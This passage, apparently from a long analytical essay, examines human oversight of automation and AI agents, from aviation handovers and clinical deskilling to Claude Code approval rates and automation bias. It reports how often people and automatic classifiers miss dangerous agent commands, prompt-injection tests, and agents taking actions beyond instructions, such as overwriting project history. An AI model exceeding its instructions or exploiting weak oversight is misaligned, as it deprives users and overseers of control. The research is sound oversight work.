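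The framework also requires any transfer of control to be explicit, because otherwise each party may expect the other to act. The system should record who or what had control, when that changed, what information supported the change, and whether the receiver took over. The receiver should learn the current state, the hazard, the task under way, the system's limitations, the available actions and the time remaining. When the first officer took over on Lion Air 610, for example, he needed to know how much nose-up trim the captain had been using.

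About a minute before the Überlingen collision, the Boeing's copilot handed control to the captain before leaving for the lavatory, and the captain confirmed the handover one second later. When TCAS issued a descent instruction, it was clear who had to act. On the Tupolev, the airline's documents named one pilot as commander and the aviation ministry's named another.

The same principle appears in ISO/IEC TS 8200, a 2024 international specification. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, say it emphasises observability, transfer of control, reaction to uncertainty and verification that people can control the system. They infer that critical infrastructure should have more autonomous AI only where people can monitor it, interrupt it and take control in time. But they also recommend full automation for tasks such as balancing an electricity grid within milliseconds, where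 people are too slow. People can't interrupt actions that fast, so the two recommendations are compatible only if people set limits beforehand and can take back control between actions.

Neither work tests its rules, though *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends that designers measure takeover times under realistic workloads. Designers also have to decide what happens if the receiver doesn't confirm. If the executor asks the nurse to take over the pump and gets no answer, it should keep watching the patient, call someone else and stop the pump if the trace worsens, rather than assume the nurse has taken over.

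These rules suggest that in the disagreement at 11 pm, the executor's stop should take effect at once. The pause could prevent a cardiac arrest if the executor is right. If the nurse is right, the patient misses very little, because a ten-minute pause at 10 mmol an hour withholds less than 2 mmol of potassium. The executor should then hand over explicitly to the nurse and doctor, who can treat the patient, order an urgent blood test and decide whether to restart.

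### Who takes the blame

When an override fails, the person who held it is an obvious target for blame. Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person's position a "moral crumple zone" in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, an operator with limited control absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

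In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman walking her bicycle across a road. Uber had prevented the software from braking hard on its own in an emergency and relied on the test driver to intervene. Prosecutors charged the driver, who had been looking at a phone, but not the company. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver can still be at fault under Elish's concept, but it raises the question of whether the blame matched each party's control over the outcome.

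Investigators disagreed in a similar way about Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. *Uncommanded Inputs* (Werfelman, 2023) reports that the Ethiopian investigators gave repeated nose-down inputs from MCAS as the probable cause. According to Aviation Week, the NTSB commented in 2022 that the crew could have recovered the aircraft by managing the event appropriately under existing procedures. Both may be correct, but the crew would have had to recover the aircraft amid a combination of alarms that Boeing had left out of its simulator tests.

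One reply to Elish is that organisations should still name a responsible person. Someone who must answer for the result has reason to demand training, information and enough time, and the organisation has reason to provide them if it wants anyone to accept the job. A nurse who is responsible for stopping infusions could refuse to watch twenty pumps at once. This works only if the nurse can refuse safely and the hospital also pays for its own failures. Otherwise, it may be cheaper for the hospital to replace the nurse after an accident than to hire a second one.

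Responsibility can extend beyond the person at the controls. According to the BFU, one cause of the Überlingen collision was that managers had for years tolerated having one controller work alone at night. In 2007, a Swiss court convicted four managers at the air traffic control company over the deaths. A hospital that makes a nurse responsible for stopping the pump should likewise have to show that the nurse can reach it in time.

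## What people catch when they approve and monitor a machine's actions

A nurse who can reach the pump in time still has to notice that something is wrong. Fitts's group warned in 1951 that people make poor monitors. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge built on that warning in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), writing mainly about process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. She argued that automating a plant leaves the operator with a job that only someone still running it by hand could do well.

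A designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves the operator the tasks the designer couldn't work out how to automate. These are usually watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

Bainbridge cites experiments from around 1950 in which even highly motivated people could not watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happened on it. An automatic alarm can replace this monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks. Some plants made operators write down the readings to keep them attentive, but people can copy numbers without taking them in. A more basic difficulty is that operators can't check each decision as the computer makes it, because the computer is there to decide faster and more accurately than a person can. They can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

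Taking over from a machine depends on skills that fade without practice. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while someone out of practice overshoots and has to correct. Operators also need to know the current state of the process. In manually controlled plants, some arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but an emergency doesn't allow that. People take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual when lack of practice has left them with less. Bainbridge added that the automated plants of her day relied on staff who had once run them by hand. A nurse who trains after the executor arrives may never have set an infusion rate unaided.

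She suggested letting operators control the process by hand for part of each shift, or practise on a simulator. She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. If a person has to check the computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make them by a method and at a pace the person can follow, even if this is less efficient. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice on the job.

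### What happens when the automation stops

Bainbridge's paper was a short argument based on other people's studies. Later experiments tested parts of the argument by giving people different amounts of automation and then switching it off. A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 of these experiments, using selection criteria that Jamieson and Skraaning call reasonable. It counted a system as more automated if the system did more within one stage of work, such as analysing information, or also took on a later stage, such as choosing what to do.

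The meta-analysis calculated a rank correlation for each experiment, where 1 means the measure always rose with more automation and −1 means it always fell.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

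More automation therefore tended to improve performance while it worked and worsen it when it failed, as Bainbridge had argued. Of the nine experiments on breakdowns, five found worse performance with more automation and four found no clear harm.

The pattern looked much stronger in the six experiments that compared machines that only analysed information with machines that also chose the action, where the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90. On the ward, this is the difference between an executor that plots the patient's potassium and one that proposes the dose. Drawing a line between the two would be useful, but only two of the six experiments appear to have tested people after a breakdown, so the correlation is weak evidence for drawing it there.

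Most of the participants were students working on simplified tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict performance in a complex plant at all, because a plant's behaviour emerges from many interacting parts. They would rather study realistic work first and draw design principles from it.

### Colonoscopy without the AI

A hospital study offers more realistic evidence on whether people lose skill. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. A standard measure of the doctor's performance is the share of patients in whom they find at least one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish centres that in late 2021 began using AI to highlight possible growths, on some days but not others. The study compared colonoscopies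 done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after.

The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% of 795 patients to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Budzyń and colleagues suggest that regular AI support made the doctors less motivated and less focused when it was off. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years of experience, so it seems unlikely that they forgot within three months how to recognise an adenoma.

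The AI may not have caused the drop, however. The centres did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those done with and without AI, because Poland had suspended its screening programme and they could take more patients from the waiting list. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London said the extra workload might explain the result (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). Patients in the second period were also slightly younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas, though the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Rates fell most at the two centres where they had been highest at the start, as would happen if those high rates were partly due to chance.

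When the doctors used the AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which was below their earlier rate without it. They may have lost some ability, with the AI making up only part of the loss, but it is equally possible that the new patients had fewer adenomas or that the doctors were hurrying.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers measured the share of patients with a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

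| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment, neither group's rate differed significantly between the first and last periods. The less experienced doctors might have improved over those months anyway, which could have hidden a decline. Three of them also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last period. The result for experienced doctors is also compatible with a modest decline.

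The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because the Polish doctors were switching between days with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any harm may disappear once the AI is gone. Even temporary harm would matter to a hospital that intends to keep its AI, because its doctors would have to work without it on the day it fails. The evidence is still thin. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review, found only one study, the Polish one, with direct evidence that clinicians lose skill after using AI.

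### How often people stop a dangerous command

The largest test of how well people catch a machine's mistakes comes from Anthropic's Claude Code. In manual mode, the agent asks for permission before it runs a command or changes a file, unless the user chooses otherwise. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approved 97% of these requests. Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93% and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

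Most commands are safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. But by June 2026, about half of the people using Claude Code from the command line had written their own rules that let certain commands run without approval, and most of these rules were broad enough to let almost anything run. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off.

To measure the catch rate, Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

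The testers refused 143 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's auto mode classifier, which reviews commands automatically, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic's figures for how often the two disagreed are enough to calculate how many commands both stopped, only one stopped, or neither stopped.

| | Automatic check blocked it | Automatic check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
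| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and the automatic check would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. The testers added little because most of the commands they caught were ones the check also blocked. They caught about 15% of the commands it blocked but only 5% of those it missed.

The testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the automatic check's rate stayed flat. Fatigue or habit could explain the decline, although testers who reached 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. Even if rest had kept every tester at the early rate, they would still have approved about five in six dangerous commands.

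### How far to trust the 13.6%

Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial reason to want this result, because agents that stop less often get more done. It reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes.

The testers also had less at stake than ordinary users. They weren't working on their own projects, and someone paid to finish a task in a test environment may reasonably assume that nothing there can do much damage. A developer whose own database was at risk would probably read more carefully. But the planted commands were clearly dangerous, and real mistakes, such as a deletion that is correct except for one folder, can be much harder to recognise. The true catch rate could therefore be higher or lower than 13.6%, but it would have to be several times higher to match the automatic check. In the earlier worked example, 13.6% was low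 enough that the drawbacks of approval outweighed its benefits.

Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using a language model to grade the harm in each. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. These sessions came from real projects, so one objection to the tester study doesn't apply. But users choose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and the percentages apply only to flagged sessions.

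The automatic check also makes mistakes. In Anthropic's test, an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond the agent's instructions, usually because it identified the danger but treated a vague request as consent. For example, it could treat a request to "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the project's history. The same version wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

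Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, also tested the check by inserting artificial attacks into records of coding work. The check missed 12% of these attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Trajectory Labs tried 720 attacks that hid malicious instructions in material the agent would read, and none succeeded in auto mode. But such attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average against the same Claude models with no check, so this test is weak evidence of how much the check adds.

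Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems, which real customers depend on. The 13.6% doesn't contradict this advice, because the tester study didn't measure careful reading. Reading one important change carefully is a different task from clicking through fifty requests. Anthropic wrote that the earlier version would arguably be a step backwards for someone who already checked every action carefully. How many people do that, and how long they can keep it up, is a separate question.

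### Whether agents wear down their overseers

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer", and they blame the design of agents more than the people who use them. Mitchell and Ghosh work at the AI company Hugging Face, and Passi works at the research institute Data & Society.

An agent's user is trying to finish a task and must also judge whether each step is safe, follow a plan with many parts, and foresee what might go wrong. The agent produces reasoning, commands and results faster than anyone can read them. Under that load people fall back on quick judgements, such as trusting an explanation because it is fluent. They also become less able to judge the agent's work, because the agent is doing the tasks that would have kept their skills fresh. Bainbridge made the same argument about operators who had too little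 to look at, but an agent's user often has the added burden of too much to check.

Mitchell and colleagues then describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate agents using people's reactions, including whether they approve. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour agents that produce confident, simplified summaries, which make careful reading even less likely. This could happen without any developer intending it. The loop is plausible but still a hypothesis, and parts of the argument rest on users' own accounts and early studies.

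Their remedies fall into six groups. The right-hand column applies them to the potassium case.

| Kind of remedy | Example | On the ward |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate friction | Users record their own view before seeing the agent's | The doctor writes down a target first |
| Choosing what needs approval | The agent presents related actions together, after software has checked what it can | The doctor sees the route, dose and rate at once, with the limits already checked |
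| Measuring the reviewer | Managers plant known errors and track review times | A practice order contains the wrong rate |
| Training | People regularly do the task without AI | The doctor works out some doses unaided |
| Workload | Breaks, rotation and shifts | Nobody approves orders all night |
| Roles | Reviewers don't gain from approving | The hospital sets no target for orders cleared |

Some ways of checking whether reviewers are paying attention conflict with other aims. Tracking how long people take over each review is a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and managers could use the data to judge staff for other purposes. Planted errors would test attention directly, but Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. A hospital might avoid this by planting errors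 only in practice orders, though doctors who know they are practising may read more carefully than they would with real orders at 2 am.

Mitchell and colleagues also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions while a longer plan is under way. The difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. The tester study gives them better support on one point, because testers who had seen more requests had a lower catch rate. But the study covered only single sessions, so it can't show whether months of approving commands erode a developer's skill.

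### Letting software do most of the checking

Anthropic has responded to approval fatigue by asking users for approval much less often. In August 2026, it made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps.

Like Anthropic, Mitchell and colleagues want software to check whatever doesn't require judgement, so that people can save their attention for decisions that do. But Anthropic mainly compares how many harmful actions each arrangement prevents. Mitchell and colleagues also want to preserve the person's ability to oversee the agent, which a count of blocked commands doesn't measure.

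Removing the approval requests also brings back Bainbridge's problem, because a user who no longer approves commands becomes a monitor who may see nothing for hours. If the automatic check then blocks the agent repeatedly, Claude Code returns to manual approval, and the user has to judge an unusual command in work they haven't been following. Removing the requests may still be worthwhile, because people who approve most of the dangerous commands they see weren't providing much protection. But when manual approval returns, the agent should explain what it was trying to do, what the check blocked and why, instead of showing only the next command.

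Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI tools, agrees that automatic checks are better than constant requests. But he notes that this one still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's results on hidden instructions. He worries, for instance, that a document could tell the agent to install an ordinary-looking software package that steals data once it runs. He prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm. This protects the user even when the person and the automatic check both fail, although an agent with less access can also do less. A potassium executor that can draft orders but has no connection to the pump can't start an infusion, even if someone approves it.

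### Plans and single commands

Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single actions, which suggests that approval may do more good when users review plans. One plan can cover dozens of commands, so the user makes fewer decisions and can give each one more time. Users also know better than the agent what they want, and they can check a plan against that. To judge a command, they have to predict its technical effects, which software can often do better.

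For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers with experience of agents, 12 of them at the researchers' own company, Microsoft. The developers set limits before the agent began and worked out plans with it, as well as watching it and reviewing its results. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) similarly treats steering an agent as a central part of oversight, alongside monitoring it and auditing its work.

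But the rejection rate doesn't measure the catch rate, which is the share of dangerous actions that people refuse. If 3 commands in 100 are dangerous and a user refuses only those three, the rejection rate is 3% and the catch rate is 100%. If 2 plans in 100 contain a dangerous step, and a user approves both but rejects 39 others for being too long or not quite what they wanted, the rejection rate is 39% and the catch rate is zero. The tester study rules out a perfect catch rate as the explanation for the 3%, at least for its testers. Nobody has run the matching test on plans, which would mean planting a dangerous step in a plan and counting how many people notice it.

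Other differences could explain the gap too. Rejecting a plan disrupts little because the agent hasn't started and can revise it, while refusing a command interrupts work in progress. People who ask for a plan may be the ones who intend to read it. If users had to approve fifty plans in a session, they might soon treat plans as they treat commands.

An agent can also take the wrong actions when its plan is sound. According to Mitchell and colleagues, some of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed trusted the agent's plan as a guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Developers who trust a plan this way may treat approving it as a reason not to check anything afterwards. For example, the administrator role that Claude chose for reading bills would have been consistent with a plan that said only "set up billing access".

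For the potassium case, the most reasonable arrangement on this evidence is to have the doctor review the plan's target, route and limits, and have software check every later command against the plan. The doctor would still give approval in person just before the pump starts. The doctor would therefore make two decisions for the first bag instead of one for every command. Before relying on either decision, the hospital could put a wrong target in some simulated plans and a wrong rate in some simulated orders, then compare how many of each error its doctors catch at the start and end of a shift.

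## How far people follow wrong advice

When a doctor approves an order with a planted error, the hospital learns that the check failed but not why. The doctor may have trusted the executor, or may have thought the dose was right from the start. Only the first is over-reliance. Researchers need to know what the doctor would have answered alone to tell the two apart.

### Recording the first answer

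One way to find out is to have the person answer before seeing any advice, then show the advice and record the final answer. If the question has a right answer, this gives two rates:

- The *rate of switching to wrong advice* applies to cases where the person was right at first and the machine was wrong. It is the share of those cases in which the person adopts the machine's answer, and it measures over-reliance.
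- The *rate of switching to right advice* applies to cases where the person was wrong at first and the machine was right. It is the share of those cases in which the person adopts the machine's answer, and a low rate indicates under-reliance.

Suppose a doctor and an executor each judge whether 100 proposed potassium doses are safe. Working alone, the doctor judges 70 correctly and the executor 80. When they agree, the doctor never changes the answer.

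| Doctor's first answer | Executor's advice | Cases | Final answer matches the executor's | Final answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 56 | 56 | 56 |
| Right | Wrong | 14 | 7 | 7 |
| Wrong | Right | 24 | 12 | 12 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Total | | 100 | 81 | 75 |

Both rates are 50% (7 of 14 and 12 of 24), so the doctor switched to wrong advice as readily as to right advice. The doctor's accuracy still rose from 70% to 75%, because the executor was right more often than the doctor. But the pair did worse than the executor alone, because the doctor corrected wrong advice 7 times and refused right advice 12 times:

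pair's accuracy = machine's accuracy + wrong advice corrected − right advice refused = 80 + 7 − 12 = 75

The final answers match the executor's in 81 cases, but that figure alone doesn't measure reliance, because in 62 of those cases the doctor had given the same answer before seeing any advice. Switching to the executor's answer in any 19 other cases would bring the total to 81, whether or not the advice was right. If all 19 switches were to right advice, the doctor would be right in 89 cases. If the doctor followed all 14 pieces of wrong advice and only five pieces of right advice, the doctor would be right in 61.

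The method has limits. Committing to an answer may make people defend it more stubbornly. Neither rate is defined when the question has no single right answer, as with the analysts who had to choose a measure of productivity.

### Flight simulators and mammograms

In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment in which people performed a simulated flight task, some with an automated aid and others with only their instruments. People with the aid made errors of omission, missing events the aid didn't mention, and errors of commission, following the aid's instructions when the instruments contradicted them. When the aid failed to report an event, they noticed the event less often than people who had no aid. *Black Box Warning* recounts the researchers' conclusion that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information or to use all of it.

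A nurse makes an error of omission if she misses a change in the heart trace because no alarm sounded. She makes an error of commission if she sets an unsafe rate because the executor recommended it, even though the correct limit is printed on the chart. The switching rates measure only errors of commission, because an error of omission involves no advice to follow.

Experience doesn't reliably protect people from following wrong advice. Requarth (2026), in *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence*, describes a study of 50 professional mammogram readers in which the six most skilled found fewer of the difficult cancers when they used computer-aided detection. Six readers are too few for a firm conclusion, but a later experiment by Dratsch and colleagues supports the same view. In that experiment, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with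 suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the readers reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

| Readers | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

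The very experienced readers resisted wrong suggestions best, but still gave the wrong grade more than half the time when they received one. These percentages compare readers' performance with right and wrong suggestions, so they don't show how often readers switched from their own first answer. Part of each drop may be because the right suggestions had improved readers' performance.

People also follow wrong advice in ordinary practice, though not always as often. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of heart traces that a computer had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases, and in 10% the error led to unnecessary drug treatment.

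### Forty-four physicians in Pakistan

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a trial, run from Lahore, that tested whether training people to use AI critically would protect them from its errors. The 44 physicians in the trial had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). For 22 physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. The other 22 received unaltered recommendations.

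Participants didn't have to use the recommendations, but about 70% in both groups did, according to NEJM Clinician. Physicians earned points for naming plausible diagnoses, listing the findings for and against them, picking the best diagnosis and proposing next steps, according to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025). The three physicians who marked the answers didn't know which group each came from.

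| | With planted errors | Without planted errors | Raw gap | Adjusted gap (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning score | 73.3% | 84.9% | 11.6 points | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Best diagnosis right | 76.1% | 90.5% | 14.4 points | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

The raw gap of 11.6 points is the difference between the two averages, 84.9 and 73.3. The adjusted gap of 14 points is the trial's estimate of the effect of the errors. It comes from a statistical model that estimates how large the difference would have been if the groups had been alike in the other respects the model takes into account. Two groups of 22 can easily differ in these respects by chance. Because the adjustment widened the gap, the group that received the errors probably had a slight advantage in them.

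Both figures are averages over all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the errors did not affect results on the other three, the raw gap on the cases with errors was about 23 points. It may have been smaller, because physicians who spotted an error could have begun to distrust the sound advice in the other cases too.

The trial can't show whether wrong advice left physicians worse off than no advice, because both groups had AI. If they would have scored 80% unaided, the flawed set of recommendations lowered their scores by about 7 points and the sound set raised them by about 5. If they would have scored 73% unaided, the flawed set did no overall harm, and the whole gap between the groups came from the benefit of the sound set. Qazi and colleagues conclude that the errors degraded performance "by inducing automation bias", which is a stronger claim than this design supports. The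 trial also didn't record physicians' first answers, so no switching rate can be calculated.

Other experiments do show people doing worse with AI than without it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises a 2023 study in which consultants using a language model gave correct answers 19 percentage points less often than those without it on a task just beyond the model's abilities. On work the model could handle, consultants using it completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster.

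Dane Morey and colleagues at Ohio State University studied a task closer to the potassium case: monitoring patients remotely and judging who would need urgent care. The participants were 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses, according to AONL's *Study offers insights on using AI in health care*. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* reports that more accurate AI predictions improved performance by 50 to 60%, while the most inaccurate ones reduced it by more than 100%. A drop that large is possible only on a measure that can fall below zero, so participants had presumably begun to rank patients in the wrong order.

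*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, published in AI Frontiers, warns that average gains can hide rare but severe failures. For example, if correct predictions improve performance by 55% and badly wrong ones reduce it by 100%, an AI that is badly wrong one time in ten still produces an average gain of about 40%, and a hospital that looked only at the average would approve it.

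### Refusing right advice

People also reject or ignore good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose written cases with or without a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives the median scores as 76% with the model and 74% without, a difference that chance could explain. On the same cases, the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so the physicians who had it missed most of what it could have added. Some may have rejected good answers, which would be under-reliance, but others may have asked it poor questions or hardly consulted it. The final scores don't show which of these happened.

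Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, counted both kinds of mistake in one experiment. They asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. Three car experts had decided the right answers. Each participant judged 16 cars with advice from GPT-5.1, and the researchers chose the cars so that the advice was right for 75% of them.

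| Out of 100 judgements | Advice was right | Advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person's answer matched the advice | 54.2 | 15.3 |
| Person's answer went against it | 20.8 | 9.7 |

The participants were right 63.9% of the time, but would have been right 75% of the time if they had copied every piece of advice. More of their mistakes came from going against right advice than from following wrong advice. Nobody recorded their first answers, so these figures don't show how often advice changed an answer. Someone whose answer matched the advice may have held that view anyway. The participants weren't car dealers, and they received a fixed payment however well they judged. A doctor with a patient at stake would probably weigh the advice more carefully.

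### When the advice and its reasons diverge

Half of Mishra and colleagues' participants also saw the separate verdicts behind the advice, one based on the car's photographs and one on its specifications. They followed right advice more often than the other half did (74.7% of the time versus 69.8%) but corrected wrong advice less often (35.8% versus 41.9%). The separate verdicts changed people's decisions only when the two agreed, and disagreement didn't make people more suspicious of the advice. Participants apparently took agreement as confirmation, although the researchers had made the advice equally accurate whether or not the verdicts agreed.

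The participants understandably gave weight to agreement, since in everyday life two sources that agree are usually more likely to be right. But three reasons for a dose aren't independent checks if they all rest on the same mislabelled blood sample.

An adviser can also reach the same conclusion as a person for reasons the person rejects, or use reasons the person accepts to reach a conclusion they reject. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) measured the personal values of 121 people, then showed them three AI advisers' replies to eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a friend's birthday or prepare for a presentation at work. One adviser recommended the option that the participant's values favoured and argued from those values. Another recommended the same option but argued from a competing value. The third argued from the participant's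 own values for the opposite option.

Participants chose the third adviser 40% of the time, the first 31% and the second 29% when asked which they would consult. Park and colleagues suggest that people may want an adviser to offer alternatives, provided it starts from what they care about. The preference faded when participants picked advisers for new tasks. Participants were also less willing to use any adviser as its authority grew. They declined all three in 12% of choices when the adviser would only be consulted, 27% when it would draft a message for review and 38% when it would act for them. The 12% and 38% figures are the most comparable because they came from the same six tasks, while the drafting tasks were different.

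The dilemmas had no right answers and the later tasks were hypothetical, so the study measures which adviser people would choose, not how far they would follow its advice. Refusing to let an adviser act is under-reliance only if the adviser would have done the task well, which nobody tested. For a hospital, the result mainly suggests that doctors who are happy to ask the executor about potassium may still not want it to start the pump.

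### Do pairs beat the better partner?

The used-car participants did worse with the machine than the machine would have done alone, and so do people in many other experiments. The meta-analysis that Li and colleagues cite, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), covers 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expresses each difference as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. A *g* of −0.23 therefore means that the pair scored lower by about a quarter of that spread.

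Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published an update in *AutoAnalysis* in October 2026. It covers only generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, and almost none of its studies were in their earlier set.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Pair compared with the person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Pair compared with the better of person or AI | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

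In both analyses, AI helped people on average, but the pair did worse than the better partner alone. The confidence intervals overlap, so the update doesn't show that pairs have become worse. Matching the better partner is a demanding standard, since a hospital may not know beforehand whether its doctors or its AI system will do better.

The 2024 averages combine tasks with very different results. When people chose from fixed options, pairs did worse than the better partner alone (−0.27). When they created something, such as text or an image, pairs did slightly better (+0.19), though that gain could be due to chance. Which partner was stronger mattered more than the type of task. Pairs did better than either partner alone when the person was stronger (+0.46), and worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (−0.54).

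Two tasks from a single series of experiments, with the same set-up and an AI of the same accuracy, illustrate this.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

According to the formula for the pair's accuracy, the bird-watchers corrected wrong advice more often than they rejected right advice, by 17 cases in 100. With hotel reviews, people rejected right advice more often than they corrected wrong advice, by 4 cases in 100. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. The people judging hotel reviews were close to guessing, so they had little basis for deciding which advice to reject.

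Newer models haven't removed the pattern, but there are exceptions. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), GPT-4o alone was right 71% of the time, more than the average person, and people working with it did better still. People working with Llama-3.1-8B, a weak model that was right only 39% of the time alone, also did much better than the model did, so they evidently did more than copy its answers.

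Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, object that most of the 2024 experiments gave people no chance to learn when to trust the machine. A typical participant made about 30 judgements in one session and never found out which were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with feedback, and in those conditions the person and machine together did about as well as the better of the two alone. But no experiment varied the feedback, so some other feature of those 10 papers could explain the difference.

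There is even less evidence on doctors. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found ten eligible studies. Two measured overall diagnostic or management scores, and their pooled results showed a gain of about 5 points with a language model, but the researchers estimate that a new study could find anything from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41. In studies that also tested the model alone, clinicians using it didn't always do better than the model.

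In the update, AI agents selected the papers and extracted the figures, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Only 171 of its 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone. Its models are also older than those now in use, because it covers only peer-reviewed papers. The most important limit for dividing a procedure is that in more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the AI advised and the person made the final decision. Only three of its experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. The update found better results where people and AI divided the work, though this too is only a correlation. Both analyses therefore provide evidence mainly about doctors who second-guess an executor's dose, and much less about a procedure in which the executor sets the dose and the nurse watches the patient.

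### Taking options away

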